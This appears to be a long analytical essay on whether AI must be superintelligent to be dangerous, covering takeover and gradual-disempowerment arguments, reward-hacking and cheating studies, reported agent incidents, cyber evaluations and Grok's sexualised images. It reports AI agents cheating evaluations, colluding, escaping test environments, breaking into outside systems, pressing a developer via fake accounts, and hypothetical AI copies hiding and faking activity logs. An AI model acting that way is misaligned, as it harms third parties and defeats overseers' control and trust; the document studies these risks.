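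People could try to unplug the AI copies. Karnofsky replies that the copies would first look for somewhere safe to run. They might get people to rent property for them through persuasion, payment or threats, or stay on a company's own servers and fake the records of their activity. Keeping the number of copies small might not help either, because most of the world's computers would then be free for any AI that broke into them.

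The weakest part of the argument is its assumption that the AIs would coordinate. Karnofsky asks readers to suppose that they work together against humanity "for some weird reason", and leaves the explanation to other posts. Copies of one model may well share a flaw, but that doesn't mean they would plan together. If a million copies all tend to cheat, and each works for a different customer, each might cheat its own customer without cooperating with the others.

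Such a workforce might also be smarter than people when taken as a whole. Genewein and colleagues define superintelligence as outperforming tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, and 317 million well-coordinated copies might do that even if none was better than a good engineer. So Karnofsky's argument works best against the idea that a single machine has to outthink everybody to take control.

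### Danger without an intelligence explosion

The machine-learning researcher Viktoriya Krakovna wrote in *Risks From General Artificial Intelligence Without an Intelligence Explosion* (2015) that she would expect general AI to be an existential risk even if she knew Good's intelligence explosion was impossible. She was answering some sceptics who dismiss the danger because they find such an explosion far-fetched.

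Some of her six reasons are familiar ones about goals, such as Omohundro's drives and the difficulty of writing down human values. She adds that companies and governments have strong incentives to build the most powerful AI they can as quickly as possible, and that even narrow programs find solutions nobody intended. In one experiment, a program that designed circuits by trial and selection was supposed to produce an oscillator, a device that generates a regular signal. Instead, it produced a makeshift radio that picked up such a signal from nearby computers.

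Her last reason is that general AI would be hard to contain. With internet access, it could break into thousands of computers and copy itself onto them. Of her reasons, this one depends least on intelligence, since computer viruses can't think at all and are already hard to get rid of.

Krakovna doubts that slow progress would keep people in control, because governments and universities react slowly and might not keep up with an AI that took months or even years to reach or pass the human level. But she expects AI to eventually overtake people in important ways. Her essay therefore shows only that the danger doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion, not that AI could take control without ever being smarter than people.

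Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, sets out more exactly what a dangerous system would need. He considers systems with three properties:

- Advanced capability: the system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion.
- Agentic planning: it makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
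- Strategic awareness: its model of the world is good enough to show what it would gain from power over people. It could work out what would happen if it tried to stop humans from switching it off about as well as a person could.

AlphaGo and Stockfish plan only moves in their own games, so they have no strategic awareness. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request counts as planning in this sense only if it writes the plan to further an objective of its own.

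Carlsmith states that advanced capability requires outperforming the best humans at something important, but does not require AGI or superintelligence. A single system that was only as good as people at everything would therefore not qualify. But he counts many smaller systems as one if they work together, so Karnofsky's workforce might qualify as a group. Either way, the AI must be able to do almost all of the work in question without people.

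Planning and strategic awareness matter because they would make an AI actively resist people. Carlsmith notes that nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it isn't trying to spread. A system that doesn't seek power can do only as much damage as its present power allows, and it won't resist correction.

Carlsmith put the chance that such systems would be possible and affordable by 2070 at 65%, and the chance that they would lead to an existential catastrophe by then at about 5%. This implies a risk of about 1 in 13 (5 ÷ 65) if people become able to build them. In May 2022 he raised the 5% estimate to more than 10%. He calls these numbers subjective and highly unstable. He warns that some systems with all three properties might not be very threatening, and says he has never heard of a good capability threshold that is both necessary and sufficient for danger.

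### Losing control slowly

The AI researcher Paul Christiano doubts that a catastrophe would begin with one powerful system taking its makers by surprise. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes two slower ways it could happen.

In one scenario, AI becomes very good at reaching goals that people can measure, while progress on goals that are harder to measure lags behind. A police force might use AI to bring down the number of reported crimes. At first this prevents some crime, but later the AI lowers the number by suppressing complaints and hiding failures, because that is easier. Officials improve the measure, and for a while this works. Eventually the system becomes too complicated for them to follow, so they need AI to correct it, and they have to judge that AI by some measure too. People might be getting richer all this time, so they may never all agree that something has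 gone wrong.

In the other story, training produces some systems that seek influence. Training might not remove them, because behaving well is a good way to gain influence. *What failure looks like* also gives a reason for hope, which is that training changes a system gradually and so may instil good aims before the system is sophisticated enough to fake them. If it doesn't, these systems would stay useful and well behaved for as long as people could recover from their failure. Then, during a war or a natural disaster, one after another might stop cooperating. Military leaders might find that automated forces ignored their orders.

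One objection is that the most influential AI systems would have the most to lose from a collapse, and so would try to prevent one. Every world leader could stage a coup on the same day, but nobody expects them to. However, order can break down without any agreement to overthrow it, as it did in China in the 1910s and 1920s, when many military commanders became warlords as the central government lost control.

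Either scenario is harder to reverse if people willingly delegate to AIs. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano imagined people handing over their work to 100 billion AI "employees". By then, AIs would be doing almost everything and wouldn't want to go back, and together they could stop anyone who tried. As a group they would be far more powerful than people, even if none of them was a genius.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control even if no machine seeks power. In its account, economies and governments serve people fairly well because people vote and choose what to buy, and because nothing works without human labour. In the United States, payments for labour make up about 60% of GDP and consumer spending about 70%. A government that relied on taxes on AI profits would have much less reason to listen to workers than one that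 relied on their taxes.

Competition would drive the change. A company that insisted on human oversight would lose business to rivals that didn't. The winners would use their wealth to influence politics and culture, which would make it harder to protect human jobs by law. Employers and workers would also stop investing in skills that AI was expected to acquire, so people would become replaceable even sooner.

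In the milder of two outcomes that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people live comfortably but have less and less say in what the economy produces. In the more severe one, AI systems outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials until many people can't afford basic goods. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in human extinction.

This route requires AI that can do nearly all kinds of work, so an image generator would not be enough. Earlier machines took over single tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to others. But AI at about the human level could be enough, because employers care about price as well as quality. An AI slightly worse than a human accountant could still replace her if it cost a hundredth as much.

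Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account leaves out resistance. The feedback loops it describes all make matters worse, but people often organise against a new technology or change their minds about it. He borrows an image from a book on the history of war, in which technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it. He makes the same objection to a scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which manipulation, surveillance, insecurity and economic disruption build up until society collapses.

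Kulveit and colleagues' partial answer is that those who resist will lose out to those who don't. This is plausible for companies in a competitive market but less certain for whole societies, which have held back from some tempting technologies, such as the genetic engineering of people. Jedlička, however, does not think resistance would make the future safe. He expects that fear of advanced AI could cause severe social conflict before the AI arrives.

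### Danger as a combination

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology, thinks AI is most dangerous when it combines autonomy, generality and intelligence (*Keep the Future Human*, 2025). By intelligence, he means competence at cognitive tasks. The chapter *Engineering the future* gives examples of systems with only one of these properties. A bot that bids in auctions is autonomous, a small language model is general, and AlphaGo is highly intelligent.

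Aguirre considers such systems the least problematic. Systems with two of the properties are riskier and will take major effort to manage. According to the essay's *Executive summary*, humans are so effective because they combine all three, so a machine that matched or surpassed the best humans in all three could replace people altogether.

Aguirre and Carlsmith would disagree about an agent that far surpassed people at hacking and persuasion but couldn't do most other jobs. Aguirre would consider it risky but perhaps manageable because it lacked generality, while Carlsmith would think it could have everything it needed to take power. Carlsmith's conditions seem the better guide, since a machine doesn't have to be good at most jobs to seize a power grid. The two views may differ little in practice, because an agent would need broad knowledge of the world to foresee how people would respond.

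If danger does need a combination, leaving out one part should make even a very intelligent machine safer. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wants to leave out agency. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) point out that people with locked-in syndrome, who are completely paralysed, may be very intelligent but cannot act on the world. They propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain what it observes and estimate how likely a statement is to be true, without pursuing any goal. They worry far more about agents. They think even an AI that had only learned to imitate people could reach superhuman ability by running many copies that communicate quickly, and that ordinary human self-preservation or moral flaws would then make it dangerous.

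Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe how such a system could work:

1. Software labels the training data. If a newspaper reports something, the data records that the newspaper made the claim on that date, and does not treat the claim as a fact. When someone in the data expresses a goal, the model has to explain it and not adopt it.
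2. The model learns to estimate the probability of a statement, given the data. Training never rewards it for what happens after people act on its answers.
3. Before giving an answer, the system estimates how much the answer would raise the odds of harm. If the increase is too large, it gives no answer.

The last step uses log-odds, which are ln(p / (1 − p)) for a probability p. The system withholds an answer if

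log-odds(harm if it answers) − log-odds(harm if it does not) > α

where α is a limit that people set in advance. Suppose the chance of harm is 1% without the answer and 2% with it. The log-odds rise from −4.60 to −3.89, an increase of about 0.7. If α is 0.5, the system stays silent.

Bengio and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous model of this kind. For a harmful plan to pass the check, the model would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. Very few possible models would do this, and training does not favour them.

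The proof applies only if its assumptions hold, and the paper gives requirements for the labelling software, not a finished algorithm. The proof also doesn't cover honest mistakes or misuse. Someone could also turn the system into an agent by asking it what to do next to reach a goal, doing it, reporting the result and asking again. So high intelligence without agency may well be safer, but people would have to avoid adding agency back, which will be hard when companies are competing to sell agents.

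### Would a dangerous AI already be superintelligent?

Some people who take the danger seriously think there is hardly any middle case, in which an AI could wipe out humanity but couldn't first make itself far more intelligent. They reason that wiping out humanity is harder than expert-level AI research, so an AI capable of the first would be capable of the second. They add that it would have a reason to improve itself before acting. If its plan had a 99% chance of success and another week of self-improvement would remove most of the remaining risk of failure, it should wait. They compare this to a nuclear reactor, which gives off little radiation below a critical point but can quickly give off many times a lethal dose above it.

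Others draw the opposite conclusion from human evolution. The first species to build a technological civilisation was probably only just clever enough to do it, and the first AI able to cause a disaster may likewise be barely capable of it. This argument is more convincing if AI improves in small steps than if each new model is much more capable than the last.

The reactor comparison works best for a lone AI that has to invent a terrible weapon from scratch. Even then, the bottlenecks Thorstad describes could slow its self-improvement, and people could refuse to give it more computers. An AI needs less intelligence when it has less to do for itself. One that people had already put in charge of armed drones and electricity grids would not have to invent anything. In the scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe, people lose control without any attack.

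In their conceptual study *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) respond to the objection that AI would need superintelligence to do so. They distinguish intelligence from autonomy, resources, authority and coordination. A system with modest abilities can have serious effects if people use it widely or let it make critical decisions, and many services that rely on one model may all make the same mistake at once.

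Dependence on an AI system can also make it hard to shut down. A hospital or bank may have the authority and physical access to turn a system off, but be unable to operate without it. The system could then stay in use without being smarter than the people who run it. Sienicki and Sienicki recommend independent backups and staff who still know how to do the work.

They are careful not to claim too much, and say that none of this demonstrates that a moderately capable system could cause an existential catastrophe. People live all over the world, many could survive without modern infrastructure, and survivors might rebuild. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore divide the total risk into two parts:

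P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C)

- E is an existential outcome: extinction, a collapse from which civilisation can never recover, or a permanent loss of human influence.
- C is a catastrophe involving AI on the scale of civilisation.
- Q is the chance of avoiding every such outcome if C happens.
- The last term covers outcomes without a catastrophe, such as gradual disempowerment.

They don't estimate any of these. If P(C) were 10% and Q were 95%, for example, catastrophes would contribute 0.5 percentage points to the existential risk.

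An AI no smarter than people could make C more likely just by being in use everywhere. It is harder to see how it would reduce Q, since survivors would have a good chance of outwitting whatever was left of it. Q would be lower if the AI made plans and fought the recovery, and lower still if it had also improved itself in the meantime. This is why the planning and strategic awareness that Carlsmith describes matter so much.

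That last possibility is the strongest point in favour of the reply. Karnofsky himself expects the human-level AIs he describes to do research that lets even more copies of them run, and they could presumably work on making themselves smarter too. The AI might then be superintelligent by the time it did the most harm, but people would have lost the ability to stop it earlier, when it was no smarter than they were.

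## Do more capable models behave more dangerously?

AI companies have released models of very different strengths, so researchers can test whether the stronger ones behave worse. The danger depends on both how often a model does something nobody wanted and how much harm it can do when that happens. A stronger model can misbehave less often but do more harm each time. Suppose a weak agent botches one job in 10 and each mistake costs $10, while a strong agent botches one job in 1,000 but has the skill and access to do $10,000 of damage each time. The weak agent's mistakes cost an average of $1 a job and the strong agent's cost $10, even though the strong agent misbehaves a hundred times less often.

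The danger also depends on how a model goes wrong. Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Soares fear a machine that persistently pursues one wrong goal. A machine that went wrong in a different way each time could still cause disasters, but it wouldn't spend years preparing to take control.

### Consistent errors and scattered errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure which kind of failure to expect. They put the same question to a model many times and split its error into two parts:

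Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and has nothing to do with prejudice here. Variance measures how widely the answers scatter around their own average. The main measure, "error-incoherence", is the share of the error that comes from variance:

Error-incoherence = Σ Variance(q) ÷ Σ Error(q), with both sums running over every question q

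A score of 0 means that the model makes the same mistake every time, and a score of 1 means that its mistakes are pure scatter. Take a question whose right answer is 10:

- Model A always answers 14. Its average is 14, so its bias is 4 and its squared bias is 16. Its answers never vary, so its variance is 0. Its error is 16 and its incoherence is 0.
- Model B answers 6 half the time and 14 the other half. Its average is 10, so its bias is 0. Every answer is 4 away from that average, so its variance is 16. Its error is also 16, but its incoherence is 1.

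Neither model ever gives the right answer, and their errors are equally large. But Model A behaves as if it were aiming at 14, while Model B isn't aiming at any particular wrong answer. Averaging many answers from each model would correct Model B's error but not Model A's.

The study used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Qwen3, a family of Chinese models. It collected at least 30 answers to most questions, which came from four sets:

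- GPQA and MMLU are multiple-choice tests of science and general knowledge. For these, the study compared the probabilities that a model gave to each option with the correct answer.
- SWE-bench asks agents to fix faults in real software. Automatic tests show which parts of each repair work.
- Model-Written Evals includes questions about risks from advanced AI. Sonnet 4 gave a different answer nearly every time to a question about being disconnected.

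On all of these, errors were more incoherent when the models had reasoned for longer or taken more actions. Hard questions take more reasoning, so difficulty might explain the pattern, and Hägele and colleagues also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate, but their errors were clearly more incoherent. By contrast, instructing a model to reason for longer improved accuracy and slightly reduced incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4.

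Larger versions of Qwen3 made fewer errors than smaller ones at every level of difficulty. Their remaining errors were more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As the models grew, bias fell faster than variance, meaning that their ability to identify the right target improved faster than their ability to move towards it consistently.

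Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced AI fails at complex tasks, the failure will more often resemble an industrial accident than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. If they are right, the classic argument for fearing superintelligence is somewhat weaker, because it assumes that an AI would pursue its goal persistently. That would not make strong models safe, since an accident such as an explosion at a chemical plant can kill thousands of people without anyone intending it.

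This conclusion calls for caution because incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, and that share can rise even when bias and variance both fall. If a model's squared bias falls from 16 to 1 and its variance from 16 to 4, its error drops from 32 to 5 and it becomes steadier, but its incoherence rises from 50% to 80%.

Hägele and colleagues also point out that their tasks had clear right answers, so there was little risk of rewarding the wrong thing. In real training, developers may reward something slightly different from what they want. A more capable model would make fewer random errors but would still pursue the wrong reward, perhaps more effectively. Most of its remaining errors could then be consistent, which is close to what Russell fears.

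The measure can also mislead because it compares separate attempts. A model that cheats in half its attempts and works honestly in the rest looks very incoherent, even if it is very determined whenever it cheats. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a case of such determination. AISI had accidentally set a model an impossible security task. The model was clearly pursuing a goal: in trying to cheat, it ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's own test systems. It did no damage.

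All the commercial models in the study date from 2025, and agents now work alone on much longer tasks. If the trend in the study continues, these agents' errors should be more scattered, though better error correction could make them less so. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's answers to each question, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers. An agent usually can't do this, because actions such as deleting a customer's files can't be repeated and averaged.

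### How often models cheat

Researchers have counted cheating more carefully than any other unwanted behaviour. AISI counts a shortcut to the goal as cheating if it breaks an explicit rule or lies outside the task. In its security tests, a model must find a string of characters hidden in a simulated computer system. Some models searched the internet for the solution or attacked a machine that wasn't part of the test.

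AISI found no clear trend, in either direction, between a model's ability and how often it cheated. Every model it checked attempted to cheat in some of its 475 runs, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, but differences that small could easily be due to chance. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 9.1%. AISI thinks the rate depends heavily on how a company trains its models. An automated monitor counted the cases and may have missed some, so the true rates could be higher.

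A newer comparison shows much larger differences. On 1 December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched a public record of its safety tests, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. It includes a test of "reward hacking", in which an agent meets a task's scoring criteria without doing the task properly. Gray Swan gave 20 models 25 scenarios each and averaged the share of runs in which they cheated. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the scenarios cover 11 environments, and the company ran each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up storage space that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

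| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

One of the most capable models in the world had the lowest rate, so greater ability doesn't have to bring more cheating. It doesn't seem to prevent cheating by itself either, since the two Claude models tied (as InternetUA's Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report (2026) also notes) even though Fable 5.2 completes about twice as many projects in the Remote Labor Index as Opus 5.5. The seven lowest rates all belong to OpenAI and Anthropic models, which suggests that the companies' training methods matter. But with 20 models from a handful of developers,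 the effects of training are hard to separate from those of ability.

Twenty-five scenarios are enough to distinguish 0.8% from 62.8%, but the difference between 0.8% and 1.1% means little. An average can also hide cheating that is concentrated in one scenario. A model that cheated in 20% of its runs on one scenario and never on the other 24 would score 0.8% (20% ÷ 25), but someone who used it for that kind of job would see it cheat far more often. Ordinary work may offer more or fewer opportunities to cheat than the scenarios do, so the 0.8% can't be used to estimate how often agents cheat in practice. The score also counts all cheats equally, regardless of how much damage they would do.

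Cheating on small tasks may still be a warning of worse behavior. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports the view that models could also cheat when more is at stake. InternetUA mentions an August 2026 Anthropic study in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved more seriously in other ways.

Other tests show newer models behaving worse. In September 2026 AISI reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra was more likely than earlier OpenAI models to tamper without permission with software that other people rely on. This is compatible with Gray Swan's result for Astra's successor because the two tests measured different behaviour. A cheating rate alone therefore can't show how likely a model is to misbehave in other ways.

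### Why the rate changes with the setting

The same model can also behave very differently under different instructions. In *Every Model Cheats* (2026), Michael Kouremetis of the security company Dreadnode reports giving 22 models the same 23 security tasks under three sets of instructions. The models cheated in 33.0% of runs with the ordinary instructions and 8.5% with the strictest, which listed forbidden actions and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. But four models cheated more under stricter instructions.

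Cheating also distorts measurements of ability. Under the ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. A careless tester could mistake a model that misbehaves often for one that is highly skilled. To avoid this, AISI reads the records of its published tests by hand, and it says that to its knowledge its results include no successful cheating.

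Whether an agent cheats also depends on what it has seen other agents do. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. Agents in a team could see a shared record of one another's work. When the record was empty, 33% cheated, compared with 94% of those that saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted. Rejecting a cheat did not stop others from copying it. Cheating also carried over to new problems. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

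In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. This is relevant to the large AI workforce that Karnofsky imagines, because bad behaviour can evidently spread through a workforce without any plan, and a test of one agent alone would not detect it. Copying a neighbour's cheating is still far from a joint plan to take power.

### How much harm a capable model could do

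The clearest recent evidence on potential harm concerns hacking. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. According to AISI, it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI then built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. It follows many practices that security experts recommend, and its builders did not deliberately leave a way in.

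On 1 December, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), AISI announced that two OpenAI models had broken into it without human help. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the figures:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | n/a | n/a |
| GPT-6 Astra | all 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
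| GPT-6.2 Astra | all 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes three conditions that made the task easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make the model refuse such work. No security team was watching the network and responding. A mistake in the setup also gave the model a head start. The result therefore doesn't show that a customer could use the public version to break into a real company. But GPT-5.6 Sol also ran without safeguards and never succeeded, so the easier conditions probably don't fully explain Astra's success.

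The missing safeguards matter less for some dangers than for others. Safeguards are meant mainly to stop customers from misusing a model. A thief might be able to remove them, and developers and testers switch them off for security tests, where an agent may stray beyond its task.

AISI thinks the results support OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cyber capability. OpenAI gives that rating to a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. Even so, the models have limits in this field, which is their strongest. When the security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware, the model solved 39% of the hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that neither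 model solved any in the top tier.

GPT-6.2 Astra's low rate of cheating is consistent with its skill at hacking. AISI notes more generally that the consequences of cheating could grow even if its rate stays the same, because stronger models may find more damaging shortcuts. If the damage per incident grows tenfold while the rate halves, the expected harm rises fivefold.

Some of the present harm comes from models well below the most capable, used by people who mean to cause it. In September, software makers were repairing flaws at record rates, but nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). By late November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre was reporting "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks. The attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness, and many of them relied on cheap models that anyone can download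 (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

### What agents have already done

Agents have also harmed outsiders when nobody meant them to. By mid-October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In June one of its agents broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of this only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident completely unacceptable.

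Outside researchers have found other traces of such activity. In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) found that agents had tried three times to hack providers of public data. The targets were the University of New Mexico and the website Data USA in May, and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare in June. The researchers link at least some of the activity to groups of agents that others had already traced to OpenAI.

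In July a group of OpenAI agents got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were looking for the answers to a security test, according to InternetUA. SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* reports that 1,200 agents had worked together to cheat before the attack. This looks much more like determined pursuit of a badly chosen goal than random error. But the goal was a test score, and we don't need to suppose that the agents wanted power over people.

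None of this required an AI that surpasses people in every field. OpenAI says that Astra, its stronger model, had no part in the break-in at Hugging Face, and even GPT-6 Astra later completed only about a fifth of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. The agents were good enough at breaking into computers, had access to the internet, and kept going when they should have stopped. Their hacking skill mattered, and so did the uneven abilities that allowed it to exceed their other skills. Martin reports that when models from several companies reached real systems during security tests that summer, in most cases they used simple methods, such as exposed passwords.

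Anthropic has had similar trouble with Claude Mythos 5, which went beyond its instructions in 9 of 43 runs of an AISI security test, in ways that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the testers had deliberately given the model internet access and had disabled its safeguards. In the most striking case, the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the models could tell they were being tested. If they could tell, their good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of how they will act elsewhere.

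How common such incidents look depends on which records are counted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases in which Claude models gained access to outside systems without permission. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. A search of about 481 million records found nothing else as serious, a rate of one incident per 120 million records. But in most of those records, the model had no chance to do such a thing. Anthropic had found three of the four cases among roughly 141,000 records of security tests in which it thought the model might have had internet access, a rate of one in 47,000. Among the 43 runs of the AISI test, where access was certain, the rate was about one in five.

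Users' complaints give a wider but much less reliable picture. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has collected 3,607 public reports of agents misbehaving. An AI model classed 40.7% of them as negligible and 3.4%, or 121 reports, as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. Nobody has verified the reports, and people are more likely to post about a deleted database than about a job that went well, so the reports can't be used to estimate how often agents misbehave. They do suggest that most of the misbehaviour people notice does little harm.

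### Safe because of limited ability

In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argued that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment. Its reasons were that the models probably lacked strong abilities to act in secret, that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely, and that existing precautions would probably prevent a disaster anyway.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, said in October that the risk was probably low as of July (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers' main reason was that the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put less trust in Anthropic's safeguards and in its success at training good behaviour, and did not think its evidence came close to ruling out misalignment. They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would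 detect a higher risk if there were one. Their review was fairly light and relied on Anthropic's own report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing.

When a model is harmless because it can't do much, that safety weakens with every improvement in ability, so it reassures us only about the present version. A model that is harmless because it has good aims should stay harmless if it becomes more capable and keeps those aims. Anthropic's own report lists as a limitation of its argument that abilities and behaviour might change suddenly as models grow.

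The margin may already be shrinking. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. That threshold concerns the ability to do AI research, on which Good's intelligence explosion depends, and a model could reach it while still failing at much ordinary office work.

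## What harm have image generators done?

People have used image generators to commit fraud and to make millions of sexualised pictures, many of them of real people who had not agreed to it. Yet image generators have none of the abilities that worry METR, such as doing research, breaking into computers or planning ahead.

### A tool without aims

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that tracks down sexual abuse images of children, also studies the tools that people use to make them. As the IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) explains, an image generator learns from pictures that come with written descriptions. It then matches the words of a request to visual concepts such as shapes, colours and objects. Many generators, including the widely used Stable Diffusion, learn by removing noise:

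1. Software adds random specks to a picture, like the snow on an old television.
2. The model guesses which part of the result is noise, with the description as a clue.
3. The software adjusts the model slightly to make its next guess better, and repeats this with a vast number of pictures.

To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, guided by the user's request. If the user wants to change a photograph, the photograph guides the model too, so a face in it can stay recognisable.

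The user supplies the aim, so the model needs no goals of its own and doesn't have to predict what will happen to the picture. It also doesn't need the planning and strategic awareness Carlsmith discusses, which matter for a machine that takes power for itself. It has to be able to depict faces and clothes, but it doesn't have to identify the person in a photograph or check whether that person has agreed to the change. It will refuse a harmful request only if its developer has trained it to refuse or added a filter.

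People faked photographs before there were computers, but making a convincing fake used to take skill and time. An image generator can now make one from a single sentence in a few seconds, often for free. Some programs, called "nudification" tools, are built only to turn photographs of clothed people into fake nudes.

The reach of fake images has changed too. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) describes four steps that somebody once had to take: find a tool, obtain a photograph, make the fake in private, and publish it elsewhere. The chatbot Grok combined all four on the social network X. The photograph was often already on X, and Grok posted the altered version publicly.

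### Grok in December 2025 and January 2026

Elon Musk's company xAI makes Grok, and in December 2025 it also owned X. Grok has an account on X, and users can reply to a post that contains a picture and ask Grok to alter it. That month xAI introduced new tools for editing images. On 31 December Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini, and interest rose sharply.

Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) found in their *New York Times* investigation, *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, up from 311,762 in the previous nine. Many users were asking it to sexualise photographs of real women and children.

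On 8 January X limited image generation through Grok's account to paying users, and the number of images fell sharply. About a week later X said that nobody could still use the account to generate images of real people in revealing clothing. Neither restriction covered Grok's separate app and website. By then, Indonesia and Malaysia had become the first countries to block Grok, according to The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*.

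### How many images?

The best-known estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that studies online abuse. It randomly sampled 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok made on X between 29 December and 8 January. CCDH classed 12,995 images in the sample, or 65%, as sexualised, which implies that Grok made about 3 million such images in 11 days, or around 190 a minute. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the results.

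In 101 of the sexualised images, the person appeared to be a child. The overall estimate for such images follows in two steps:

- 101 ÷ 20,000 = 0.505% of the sample.
- 0.505% of 4.62 million (the unrounded total) is about 23,300 images.

Another random sample would have contained a slightly different number. For a rare kind of image, the typical variation is about the square root of the count, and √101 is about 10. Statisticians usually allow for twice that, so the count could easily have been anywhere from 81 to 121. That margin of about 20% either way puts the total between roughly 19,000 and 28,000. A similar calculation for the 3 million gives a margin of only about 1%, because the sample contained so many sexualised images.

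Sampling error is therefore a minor problem for the larger figure, and the definition of "sexualized" matters far more. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* points out that CCDH counted pictures of people in swimwear or underwear. CCDH also didn't look at users' requests, so its total includes images of invented people and can't show how many of the real people had consented. Some users may have been altering pictures of themselves.

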